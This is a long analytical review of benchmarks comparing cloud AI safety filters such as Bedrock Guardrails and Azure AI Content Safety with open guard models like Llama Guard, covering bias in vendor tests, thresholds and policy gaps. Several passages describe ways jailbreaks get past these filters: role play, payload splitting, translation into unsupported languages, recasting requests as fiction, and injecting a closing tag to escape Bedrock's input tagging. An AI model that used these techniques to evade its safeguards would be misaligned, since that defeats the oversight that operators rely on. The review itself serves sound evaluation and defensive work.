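PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful. The team made the look-alikes by removing the harmful prompts from a public jailbreak set. Awesome ChatGPT Prompts is a popular collection of prompts, most of which ask a chatbot to play a role, such as an interviewer or a travel guide. Bedrock flagged about 94% of the prompts in this collection, presumably because its prompt-attack filter treats role-play instructions as a sign of a jailbreak. A company could avoid many of these false alarms by weakening or switching off that filter,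 but it would probably catch fewer of the advanced jailbreaks.

Enkrypt AI's test therefore can't settle whether Bedrock tells attacks from harmless prompts better than Llama Guard does. Bedrock flags more of both.

### Does the seller's product come first?

Enkrypt AI's own API came first on only one of the five attack sets, the long prompts that the company had assembled itself. That result gave it the highest average of the 22 configurations tested, but without the long prompts it would rank tenth. The company has an interest in weak results for its larger rivals, and it advertises another of its tests, *When Guardrails Bend*, as revealing "critical vulnerabilities in major cloud providers' AI safety systems". But its published scores don't always favour its own product, which Bedrock beat on both SAGE and the advanced jailbreaks.

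The pattern is clearer in other vendors' tests. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their employer's DKnownAI Guard with Bedrock, Azure and Lakera Guard. They drew 1,018 prompts at random from eight public sets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, and sorted them by hand into 852 that a filter should block and 166 that it should allow.

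| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |

DKnownAI Guard caught the most unsafe prompts and flagged the fewest safe ones. It caught only ten more unsafe prompts than Lakera Guard and flagged only one fewer safe prompt than Bedrock, and either difference could easily be due to chance. But it caught 79 more unsafe prompts than Bedrock, a difference too large to be due to chance.

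Li and colleagues used settings that favoured Azure. They ran both Prompt Shields and the four harm categories, and counted a prompt as blocked if either flagged it, even at the lowest severity. This is probably the main reason Azure did so much better here than in Enkrypt AI's test. It may also explain why Azure flagged the largest number of safe prompts.

The labels are the weak point. All 1,018 prompts were marked as malicious or harmful in their original collections, and the company's reviewers decided which 166 posed no real threat. According to the listed procedure, they did this before running the filters, so they couldn't have adjusted the labels to fit the results. But they probably applied their own company's idea of a threat, which DKnownAI Guard was also built around. A rival with a slightly different policy then loses points on borderline prompts. Li and colleagues say that the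 safe prompts are all borderline and that false alarms on them don't reflect a deficiency in the filters, yet they later call Azure's false alarms a deficiency.

NeuralTrust, another company that sells filters, ran a much larger test in July 2026, with 10,800 jailbreaks and 10,800 safe prompts in nine languages. Its own detector caught 92% of the jailbreaks. Bedrock caught 74% at its most sensitive setting, and Azure Prompt Shields caught 33%. NeuralTrust wrote the prompts around its own categories of attack and acknowledges that this gave it a "home-field advantage".

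Fiddler's own model also narrowly came first in Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025). Its F1 on jailbreaks was 0.94, compared with 0.92 for Bedrock and 0.87 for Azure. On toxic text it scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for both Bedrock and OpenAI's moderation API and 0.77 for Azure. Fiddler AI used public datasets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and tested none of its rivals' guard models.

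Even if no one cheated, the published tests will tend to be ones the seller won, because a company that came third in its own test could decide not to publish it.

### A maker with nothing to sell

Developers with no commercial interest can also come first in their own tests. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a filter for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and released its weights. Their paper, *LionGuard 2*, compares it with Bedrock, Azure, Google Model Armor, OpenAI's moderation API and two versions of Llama Guard on unaltered text. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100. RabakBench contains Singlish, the local mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and other languages, and the other three sets are in general English.

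| Filter | RabakBench, Singlish | BeaverTails | OpenAI's moderation set | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 100.0 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 51.3 | 74.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.2 | 68.2 | 82.2 | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 67.0 | 77.5 | 98.0 |

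LionGuard 2 led by more than 18 points on Singlish, the kind of text it was designed for, but scored lowest in the table on OpenAI's set. Tan and colleagues also translated every filter's categories into the six harms that LionGuard 2 recognises and ignored anything a rival flagged outside them. The test data and harm categories can therefore favour a developer's own filter even when the developer has no sales motive.

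The comparison among the other filters is more useful, because GovTech sells none of them. All three cloud-platform filters beat both versions of Llama Guard on Singlish. On general English, Bedrock was about level with the Llama Guards overall, while Azure and Model Armor were behind on all three sets.

Tan and colleagues also ran one of the few tests here that measured a cloud-platform filter before and after the same change. They made five copies of each Singlish text with random misspellings and changes to punctuation and capital letters. The F1 of OpenAI's moderation API fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while that of LionGuard 2 fell from 87.1 to 85.6. This is only weak evidence that cloud filters are more fragile, because the test covered one cloud filter, the changes were random rather than chosen to evade detection, and the guard model was the testers' own. LionGuard 2 also uses an OpenAI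 service to turn text into numbers before classifying it, so reliance on a provider's closed model can't by itself explain the difference. F1 is also hard to interpret here, since the older LionGuard 1's score rose from 58.4 to 64.2 on the noisy text, which could mean that it flagged more of everything.

### Matching the false-positive rates

NeuralTrust's own figures contradict its claim to have compared the filters at the same false-positive rate, which would have removed one source of bias. Its jailbreak detector flagged 2.3% of safe prompts, roughly 250 of the 10,800. The rates for Bedrock and Azure round to 0.0%, which means at most five prompts each.

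NeuralTrust could have raised its detector's threshold until the detector flagged about as few safe prompts as Bedrock did. When it raised the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, the false-positive rate fell only from 2.3% to 2.1%, so most of the false alarms scored above 0.95. A threshold high enough to remove them might also remove many correct detections. The reported 18-point lead over Bedrock would therefore probably shrink if the two had similar false-positive rates, but the published figures are not enough to work out by how much.

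Fiddler AI compares filters even more loosely, by "best F1", the highest F1 each filter reaches at any threshold. Fiddler's model returns a continuous score, so the company had many thresholds to choose from, while Bedrock and Azure offered only a few levels. Fiddler and Bedrock differ by 0.02 in best F1, so the wider choice of thresholds alone might determine which ranks higher. Closer matching may now be possible because, according to AI Radar, which summarises AWS announcements, a new Bedrock interface returns confidence and severity scores from 0 to 1.

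Matching two filters' false-positive rates works only for the kind of text used to match them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares prompt-injection detectors on harmless text, including the output of tools that agents use. One open detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67% in another. Across detectors, the false-positive rate on ordinary text did not predict the rate on tool outputs. Two filters matched on customer emails could therefore flag harmless tool outputs at very different rates.

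Other parts of the test design matter as much as the threshold. If someone without a product in the test had supplied the prompts and labels, DKnownAI Guard and NeuralTrust would have lost their main advantage. Public datasets help with this, but models may have been trained on them, as Young suspected of the guard models he tested. Fiddler AI says none of its test examples were in its training data, but outsiders can't check this.

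### Cloud filters attacked on their own

The remaining tests attacked cloud-platform filters but no guard models. They can't show which kind performs better, but they give some idea of what the cloud filters catch at default and stricter settings.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers three major, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own AI security products but did not include any in the test. Before March 10, 2025, the researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting and tested the platforms with 1,000 safe prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had already worked on a chatbot.

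| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter | Safe prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and 125 more safe prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions.

Most of the jailbreaks that got past the input filters used role play: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. This may be because role play is an effective disguise, as Unit 42 concludes, or because it was the most common technique among the 123 prompts. The report doesn't give the total number of prompts that used role play. Platform 1's figures also leave seven jailbreaks unaccounted for, with 65 blocked and 51 missed.

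Unit 42 also ran the jailbreaks with the input filters off. All three platforms used the same language model, which refused 109 of the 123 prompts by itself. The output filters then stopped between 8 and 13 of the remaining 14. A test that counted every harmless outcome as a "block" would have given this setup a score of 89% from the model's refusals alone.

This matters for Wavestone's result, the best for cloud filters in any of these tests. Wavestone first ran Bedrock, Azure, Model Armor and several other products, all on default settings, on a public dataset in which about a third of the prompts were malicious. The three cloud filters each had an F1 above 80%. Azure flagged no legitimate prompts, so it must have caught at least two-thirds of the malicious ones to reach that score.

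The comparison with the other products is less reliable. Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, and LLM Guard marked every prompt as benign. LLM Guard caught 60% of malicious prompts in the Edinburgh study, so its failure to catch any here seems to reflect its configuration more than its ability. Testing products on their default settings can favour cloud filters, which arrive ready to use, over open toolkits, which may do little until a developer sets them up.

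Wavestone then attacked the three cloud filters with Promptfoo, an automated tool that generates jailbreaks and prompt injections, and reports that each filter blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. It sent the attacks through a pipeline made up of an input filter, Google's Gemma 2 9B model and an output filter. Prompts that the filter missed but Gemma refused may have counted as blocked, and Unit 42's figures suggest that such refusals could account for a large part of the total. Running the same attacks without a filter would have shown how large that part was.

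Sendín (2026) reports much lower detection rates in *Inside AI Guardrails*. His employer, the consultancy ML6, tested four services at or near their default settings on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. Most of the harmful prompts were prompt injections or attempts to get round a company's policy.

| Filter | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| Azure, with Prompt Shields | 36.2% | 10.9% |
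| Cisco AI Defense | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Google Model Armor | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Cisco AI Defense, a specialist commercial service, had the highest F1 score in a test that included no downloadable guard model. Sendín's biography mentions collaboration with Cisco. That doesn't make the result wrong, but readers have nothing to check it against because ML6 also wrote the dataset.

Bedrock's poor result is surprising because Wavestone found that it blocked more malicious prompts than any other product it tested. Language is a likely reason, since in the LionGuard 2 study Bedrock's F1 on RabakBench fell from 69.6 in Singlish to 21.1 in Chinese, while Azure's stayed at 66. Sendín doesn't say which of Bedrock's two tiers ML6 used.

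### How Wavestone and POLY-GUARD can both be right

Wavestone ranks the cloud filters among the best products, but they missed most violations in POLY-GUARD. For example, Kang and colleagues found that in conversations that broke rules based on the EU AI Act, Azure caught an average of 0.1% of violations and Bedrock 31%. The Wavestone and POLY-GUARD tests both used default settings, so the settings can't explain why their results differ.

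The type of prompt probably explains most of the difference between the Wavestone and POLY-GUARD results. Wavestone's attacks were overt, telling the model to ignore its rules or using a known jailbreak to ask for something harmful or private. POLY-GUARD's unsafe items are ordinary sentences that break a rule, such as a request for help in hiding a conflict of interest. They contain no trick for a jailbreak detector to find, and many fall outside the subjects that a content filter covers. An attack can therefore be easier to catch than POLY-GUARD's unaltered text, because a filter can detect the trick itself.

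NeuralTrust's results show the same contrast within a single test, with the products and settings held constant. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught, with Bedrock at its most sensitive setting:

| Type of attack | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure Prompt Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 96% | 70% |
| Role play | 90% | 42% |
| Payload splitting | 62% | 18% |
| Indirect attack | 51% | 0% |

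Both filters did best on instruction overrides, which openly tell the model to disregard its rules, and much worse on less obvious attacks such as payload splitting, which breaks a harmful request into pieces. A test made up mainly of overrides would therefore produce results like Wavestone's, while one made up of indirect requests would produce results closer to POLY-GUARD's. NeuralTrust wanted its rivals to do badly, so it had no reason to exaggerate how well they handle overrides.

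NeuralTrust also altered its prompts in ten ways, including typos, look-alike characters and encoding, but it reports the effect only on its own models. Its jailbreak detector caught slightly more attacks after most of the changes, which the company attributes to the disguise being a warning sign. Granite Guardian behaved in the same way, but it also flagged safe prompts with odd spelling. NeuralTrust reports about 129,600 scored inputs per model, which equals 21,600 original prompts plus ten altered versions of each of the 10,800 attacks. If that is how the company reached the figure, it altered no safe prompts and couldn't have noticed whether its detector wrongly flagged them too.

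Settings do explain some of the other disagreements. On NeuralTrust's toxic texts, Azure caught 27% at its default setting, which flags content of medium severity and above, and 84% when it also flagged low severity. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 0.1% or below. This is the clearest evidence so far of how much a stricter setting would help Azure. At the stricter setting, Azure caught 98% of identity-based hate, compared with 94% for NeuralTrust's own model. In POLY-GUARD, Azure at its default setting caught only 20% of the hate speech based on Instagram's rules.

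The stricter setting probably wouldn't close that whole gap, because POLY-GUARD includes veiled hate speech and closely matched safe posts, while NeuralTrust's safe prompts seem to have been easy for both cloud filters. But Azure's default results reflect a threshold that a company can quickly change.

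## Why a platform filter may generalise poorly

A company can change a threshold in minutes, but other possible causes of weak results are harder to fix. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first model of that name, gives four reasons why moderation APIs fall short as chatbot filters. The APIs don't distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, enforce a fixed policy, can't be fine-tuned by customers, and run on small, conventional models. Meta had a reason to stress these faults because it was introducing an alternative, and the list describes the services available in December 2023.

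Some of the proposed causes limit a filter's coverage, meaning the kinds of harm it can recognise in plain text. A filter that doesn't cover fraud misses a fraudulent request however the user words it. Other causes limit robustness, so the filter catches a plain request but misses an altered version of it.

### A policy that leaves out the harm

Azure AI Content Safety's four harm categories cover more than their names suggest. As of June 2026, Microsoft puts child grooming under sexual content, and weapons, stalking and terrorism under violence. But the definitions don't mention fraud, illegal drugs or insecure code. Bedrock's Misconduct category does cover requests for help with crime or fraud, according to the January 2026 version of AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. For Google Model Armor, Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* lists hate speech,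 harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content as of July 2026, plus a child-safety check that customers can't switch off.

If policy is the cause, Azure should miss fraud even in unaltered text, and Bedrock should miss less of it. On POLY-GUARD's unaltered finance items, Azure missed every violation and Bedrock missed about half, which fits this prediction.

Inan and colleagues broke Azure's results down by category, which allows a closer check. They took prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot, had Meta's in-house red team (staff who attack the company's own models) label them, and kept a random quarter for testing.

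| Category in Meta's test set | Place in Azure's policy | Caught by Azure | Caught by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Own category | 96.0% | 88.5% |
| Sexual content | Own category | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| Violence and hate | Two categories | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Partly, under violence | 65.7% | 94.3% |
| Criminal planning | Only where violent or sexual | 41.4% | 88.4% |
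| Illegal or controlled drugs | None | 10.5% | 91.0% |

Azure did about as well as Llama Guard on self-harm and sexual content, but it did worse the further a category was from Azure's own policy. Llama Guard's results varied little between the categories, which all came from Llama Guard's policy. Azure's lead on self-harm means little because that category had only about two dozen prompts.

Inan and colleagues tried each of Azure's severity thresholds and kept the one with the highest average precision on the dataset, rather than using a default. The reported precision and recall imply that Azure flagged about 13% of the safe prompts and Llama Guard about 11%, so the difference on drugs didn't come from Azure being more cautious about flagging.

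Policy mismatch is a coverage problem, but it can make a filter look robust. If Azure already misses a request about drugs, altering the request can't add to Azure's robustness loss. Policy mismatch also doesn't explain every miss on unaltered text, since Azure missed most of POLY-GUARD's Instagram hate speech, which Azure's policy clearly covers.

### Learning from comments

Companies built the first moderation services, such as Jigsaw's Perspective, to check what people post. Harmful comments usually insult or threaten someone, and they tend to contain recognisable words. A harmful prompt, however, is often a polite request for information. A classifier trained on comments might therefore learn to detect abusive vocabulary and miss a dangerous question that contains none.

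Skewed data makes poor generalisation more likely. Hartmann and colleagues describe a collection of hateful tweets in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on part of such a collection can do well on the rest by learning that author's habits rather than what makes a tweet hateful.

This theory predicts false alarms on harmless sentences that name a minority, misses on hate speech without slurs, and large drops in detection when an attacker disguises the telltale words. Hartmann and colleagues found the first two problems in commercial services, but the Microsoft and Amazon products they audited were older ones, and they did not test the keyword attack.

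Nobody outside the companies knows what text the current products were trained on. Microsoft lists prompts to generative AI services among the uses of Azure AI Content Safety, alongside game chat and online marketplaces, but doesn't say what text it used to train the classifiers.

The Llama Guard study gives little support to the theory that the older services do poorly on text written by a language model because they were trained on human comments. If the theory were right, they should have done worse on a chatbot's answers than on people's prompts. Instead, Azure caught 56% of unsafe answers and 52% of unsafe prompts, and Perspective caught 25% and 22%. The comparison is only a rough check, because prompts also differ from comments, and harmful answers may be more explicit than the requests that led to them.

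Training on prompts doesn't stop a filter from relying on particular words either. Llama Guard 2 missed most of the prompts it had previously detected when Bassani and Sanchez disguised the keywords. There is good evidence that both platform filters and guard models depend on particular words, but very little evidence that training on comments is the reason. Published training data for Azure or Bedrock would help settle this.

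### Thresholds and what they let through

Microsoft said in June 2026 that Azure's default text filter blocks content of medium severity and above. Bedrock's console defaults to medium strength for the five harm categories and high strength for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* by Turbot, a company that sells tools for managing cloud accounts. At medium strength, Bedrock blocks text that it classifies as harmful with medium or high confidence and allows text that it classifies as harmful with low confidence. Model Armor customers set a minimum confidence level in a template, and the "low and above" setting includes every level from low to high, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

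Low is therefore the weakest filter strength on Bedrock, the opposite of its meaning on Azure.

Azure's default threshold starts at medium severity, so the filter is meant to let through anything Microsoft defines as low severity. That includes stereotypes and prejudiced opinions, which count as low-severity hate, and requests for instructions on drastic weight loss, which count as low-severity self-harm. Azure could therefore classify a veiled insult correctly and still pass it. A company that lowers the threshold to catch stereotypes may also block text that defends minorities, because Microsoft puts "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups in the low band too.

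Under these definitions, the threshold could also affect robustness. Microsoft grades violent scenes in fiction as low severity if the text doesn't glorify or endorse the violence. An attacker who rewrites a violent request as a scene from a novel might therefore lower its severity from medium to low, which the default threshold would allow. But Microsoft grades requests for instructions on hurting someone as medium or higher, so a classifier that detected such a request inside the story should still flag it.

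Unit 42 tested the input filters at their strictest settings, so cautious defaults can't explain the role-play jailbreaks that got past them.

A stricter threshold never raises a filter's FNR on the same texts, but it can raise or lower the robustness loss. Suppose an attacker's rewriting lowers each prompt's severity by one grade on Azure's scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6:

| Severity before and after rewriting | Threshold at Medium (4 and above) | Threshold at Low (2 and above) |
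|---|---|---|
| 4, then 2 | Caught, then missed | Caught both times |
| 2, then 0 | Missed both times | Caught, then missed |

Changing Azure's threshold from Medium to Low makes the filter look more robust if most of a benchmark's original prompts score severity 4, but less robust if most score 2, even though the Low threshold catches more of those prompts. A robustness loss measured at one threshold therefore doesn't apply at another.

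Results for OpenAI's moderation API are the clearest sign that a threshold can create most of an apparent performance gap. On ToxicChat, Yuan and colleagues found that the API's F1 was little more than a third of Llama Guard's. Inan and colleagues tested the same two products on the same dataset but measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure covers all thresholds, so a badly chosen one doesn't lower it. OpenAI's API scored 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.626. The API probably ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones nearly as well as Llama Guard did, but had too high a threshold for that kind of text. The two teams may have tested different versions of the API, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

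NeuralTrust's results at two settings show that the threshold matters for Azure too, but the POLY-GUARD comparison at similar false-positive rates suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. One of Kang and colleagues' main findings is a "conservative bias" in guardrails generally, not just those on cloud platforms. In their tests, guardrails often missed harmful text in exchange for fewer false positives.

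### Which text the filter sees

A classifier can only assess the text it receives. According to its overview page, which appears to date from 2024, Azure AI Content Safety limits a prompt to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens of English, and customers should split longer texts. An attacker could spread a request over several pieces that each look harmless. If the cap were a major cause of weak results, then compared with guard models, Azure should do well on short attacks and badly on long ones.

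In Enkrypt AI's results, long prompts were the only attack set on which Azure scored higher than Llama Guard. Guard models also have length limits. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold both the policy and the conversation.

Bedrock's prompt-attack filter also depends on developers labelling text correctly. A developer's own instructions to a chatbot can look like an attack, because both tell the model how to behave. AWS therefore advises developers to put tags around the user's text. The filter then checks only the tagged text, so it misses attacks in anything the developer leaves untagged.

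Attackers can also exploit the tags themselves. Each tag includes a suffix that the developer chooses. If the suffix never changes, a user who learns it can write the closing tag in the middle of a message and put an attack after it. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random suffix for every request (as of July 2026). This weakness is in the software around the classifier, so a benchmark that sends isolated prompts won't detect it. A similar attack may work against Llama Guard, whose instructions mark the start and end of a conversation with fixed text.

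Some text never reaches the filter. As of May 2026, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails does not filter the reasoning that some models write before they answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Customers can send this reasoning to a guard model, but Wu and colleagues found that guard models classify reasoning less accurately than prompts.

### Languages and service tiers

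Language limits fit the evidence better than length limits do. Bedrock's Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. If the testers used that tier, this limit would explain Bedrock's poor results on Chinese in the LionGuard 2 study and on Dutch in ML6's test. Microsoft trained and tested Azure's harm classifiers on eight languages, including Chinese but not Dutch.

A filter may not work equally well in every language its vendor advertises. A January 2026 product page for Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* advertises support for more than 100 languages, but the technical documentation warns that accuracy may vary outside eight listed languages. Language is also a problem for guard models such as the first Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned entirely on English.

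Poor support for Dutch weakens a filter's coverage of ordinary messages from Dutch speakers. It also makes the filter less robust, because an English speaker can translate a request into Dutch to try to get it past the filter.

The Standard tier may fix some of these weaknesses. At launch, AWS said the tier supports up to 60 languages and recognises harmful content despite typos. It also checks for harmful text in code comments, variable names and strings, which Classic doesn't. These changes are directly relevant to POLY-GUARD's code domain, where the older Bedrock filter caught 37% of violations.

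Customers who opt in to Standard also face a modest increase in delay, according to *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE. Many may therefore have stayed on Classic. A researcher could test AWS's claim by sending the same misspelled prompts, both safe and unsafe, to both tiers. If Standard catches more harmful prompts but also flags far more harmless ones, it has the same fault as the smaller Granite Guardian.

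### What customers can and can't retrain

A company that downloads a guard model can train it further on its own examples, including attacks that have already worked. This can take relatively little data. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, and it performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. Customers of a cloud filter can't retrain the provider's classifier in this way. If that is an important cause of poor generalisation, their filters should keep failing on local slang, unusual policies and repeated attacks.

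Cloud customers can extend a filter in some ways. Microsoft explains that Azure's custom categories feature trains a new model on examples a company supplies. A bank could create a category for investment fraud. But according to the 2024 documentation, the feature accepts only 1,000 characters at a time and works well only in English. Bedrock's closest equivalent is the denied topic, which a customer describes in words. The limit is 200 characters in Classic and 1,000 in Standard, enough to distinguish illegal investment advice from ordinary questions about shares.

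Custom categories and word filters mainly improve coverage. Adding a fraud category for a bank doesn't make Azure's violence classifier better at reading disguised text, and the new category may have its own weaknesses. Bedrock's word filters match exact words or phrases, so a misspelling is enough to get past them. Benchmarks that use default settings exclude these additions, so they underestimate the coverage available to customers who set them up.

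Cloud filters can also change after a company has tested them. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, as of October 2026, AWS periodically updates the models behind Bedrock Guardrails, partly to deal with new attacks. The updates apply automatically, and AWS recommends that customers keep testing. Microsoft gives notice of some changes, such as the retirement of older API versions, which *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* announced in October 2024. But an API version defines how software communicates with the service, and doesn't by itself identify the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues compiled details of five moderation services but could give a model date for only two.

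Updates are likely to make a cloud filter's test results drift over time in either direction, so they are no reason to expect the filter to be weaker on any given day. Automatic updates can help a customer under attack, because one fix reaches everyone. A downloaded guard model stays the same until its user replaces it, so test results remain valid but known weaknesses go unfixed.

### Is hosting itself the cause?

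Moving a classifier to another company's server doesn't change what it has learned, so being tied to a platform doesn't in itself explain why a filter would generalise poorly. If hosting matters, the cause must be something that comes with it, such as the threshold, how the text is prepared, the updates or the attacker's access to the weights.

The Llama Guard paper provides a useful test of this idea because it compares filters on Meta's data, OpenAI's data and a dataset that neither company made. The figures are average precision on prompts. Azure is missing because it doesn't return the continuous scores needed to calculate average precision.

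| Filter | Meta's test set | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

OpenAI's API scored far below Llama Guard on Meta's data but slightly above it on OpenAI's own, which suggests that being hosted doesn't in itself make a filter worse. On ToxicChat, which neither company created, Llama Guard led by only 0.038. As with F1, scores aren't directly comparable across datasets, but the filters can be ranked within each one.

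Llama Guard's lead on Meta's test set was much larger than the OpenAI API's lead on OpenAI's, partly because Meta's policy is broader. On Meta's test set, OpenAI's API scored 0.035 for guns and 0.085 for drugs, which its categories don't cover. It also trailed Llama Guard on violence and hate, which both policies cover, scoring 0.666 against 0.857. Llama Guard was trained on prompts from the same collection, labelled by the same people, so its training data reflected Meta's own standard for violence and hate.

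Llama Guard's makers can write a new policy into its instructions without retraining it, which helped it on OpenAI's data. It scored 0.837 with its original policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories (the figure in the table), and 0.872 with descriptions and two to four examples for each category. The last score beat OpenAI's API. This flexibility is an advantage over a service with fixed categories, but it raised the score on this dataset by only 0.035.

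Guard models that run outside any platform also have large gaps in coverage. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on finance, medicine and law, where specialist terms can hide a harmful purpose. In one example, a user asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. Haircuts are reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk. Choi and colleagues, who work at the Korean university KAIST and at KakaoBank, report that their own guard model beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers.

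The study's model had an advantage because the same process produced its training data and the 2,275 test items, although specialists checked the test labels. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage betting is labelled harmful, though the practice is often legal. But the study shows that developers can improve a filter's coverage by adding specialist examples, without changing where the filter runs.

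Hosting also can't explain the difference between Azure and Bedrock on POLY-GUARD's cybersecurity violations. Both filters are hosted, but Azure missed nearly all of the violations and Bedrock missed only a fifth.

Hosting could make a filter more robust. A provider sees attacks on many customers and can respond with a single update. It can also normalise text before classifying it, for example by replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters, removing invisible characters and decoding common encodings. AWS says its updates address new attacks but doesn't say whether Bedrock normalises text. A company using a guard model could add the same step, so this advantage would come more from good maintenance than from hosting.

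The best counterargument is that a provider selling one service to schools, banks and game studios may prefer a short list of harms and a cautious threshold that few customers will complain about. The platform business would then be an indirect cause of weak coverage. But the provider could choose differently, as AWS did by including misconduct in its policy.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

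Researchers could test the effect of hosting by running one set of weights in two places. They could take a guard model that a cloud provider also offers as a service, run a copy on their own machine, and send both the same safe and unsafe prompts in plain and perturbed form. The difference in FNR on plain prompts would show how hosting affects the filter's ability to catch ordinary harmful text. Its effect on robustness would be:

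(hosted FNR after − hosted FNR before) − (local FNR after − local FNR before)

Suppose an attack raises the hosted copy's false-negative rate from 20% to 38% and the local copy's from 10% to 28%. The hosted copy's rate is 10 points higher both with and without the attack, but the attack raises each copy's rate by the same 18 points. Hosting would then have made the filter weaker overall without making it less robust to the attack.

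If the researchers also built the hosted version, they could predict the result almost with certainty, because the same weights and settings give nearly the same answers anywhere. The test is informative only if the hosted version keeps the provider's usual text handling, threshold and limits. If the two versions give different results, the researchers could change one feature of the local copy at a time to find the cause.

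| Change to the local setup | Cause tested | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the policy to Azure's four harms | Policy mismatch | More fraud gets through, by about the same amount before and after perturbation |
| Fine-tune one base model on comments and another copy on prompts, with equal amounts of data and the same policy | Training data | The copy trained on comments loses more when keywords change |
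| Use the provider's default threshold | Threshold | The local error rates move towards the hosted ones |
| Split texts at the provider's length limit | Service limits | Extra misses appear only in long texts |
| Keep the local copy fixed and retest both every month | Updates | The hosted results drift while the local ones stay constant |

Llama Guard suits the policy test because Meta trained it to ignore categories missing from its instructions. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted an example's violated category from the instructions and relabelled the example "safe". Researchers could therefore stop the model from flagging fraud by removing that category from the instructions, without altering the weights.

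A similar test might be possible for Azure, because Microsoft also offers a version of Content Safety that customers can run in a container on their own servers. Comparing it with the online service would be fair only if Microsoft confirmed that both use the same model.

The version with public weights would leave out the protection that keeping weights secret gives against optimised strings. To measure that protection, the researchers could fine-tune a private copy, give its weights to one team of attackers, and limit a second team to sending it prompts.

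## How to run a fair comparison

A company choosing between a cloud-platform filter and a guard model can measure which works better on the kind of text it handles, even if it doesn't know why one does better. The seven steps below explain how, and each prevents an error that could change the result.

### 1. Write one policy

Testers start by writing a policy that sets out what counts as unsafe. They then note which of each filter's categories, if any, covers each rule in the policy. None of Azure's four categories covers fraud, for example. Each test item needs a label under the policy and a note of which filters are meant to cover it.

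Suppose 60 of 100 unsafe items fall under Azure's categories and the other 40 are about fraud, which Azure doesn't cover. If Azure catches 45 of the 60 and none of the fraud, its false-negative rate (FNR) is 25% within its categories and 55% overall. The 25% measures how well the classifier detects the harms it covers. Buyers also need the overall rate to estimate how much unsafe content will get through, but reporting only that rate would make a missing category look like poor detection.

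Two people should do the mapping separately, before anyone runs the filters. Someone who has already seen a filter's misses may be tempted to call them out of scope.

### 2. Match the false-positive rates

Testers should set each filter's threshold so that all the filters flag the same share of harmless text. Otherwise, a filter that flags more of everything will seem better at detecting harmful text. They should choose the thresholds using harmless texts kept out of the test, because thresholds chosen on the test items will suit those items better than new ones.

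*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the threshold for each of four guard models so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With that many prompts, the uncertainty range for the true false-alarm rate is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. With only 200 prompts and two false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

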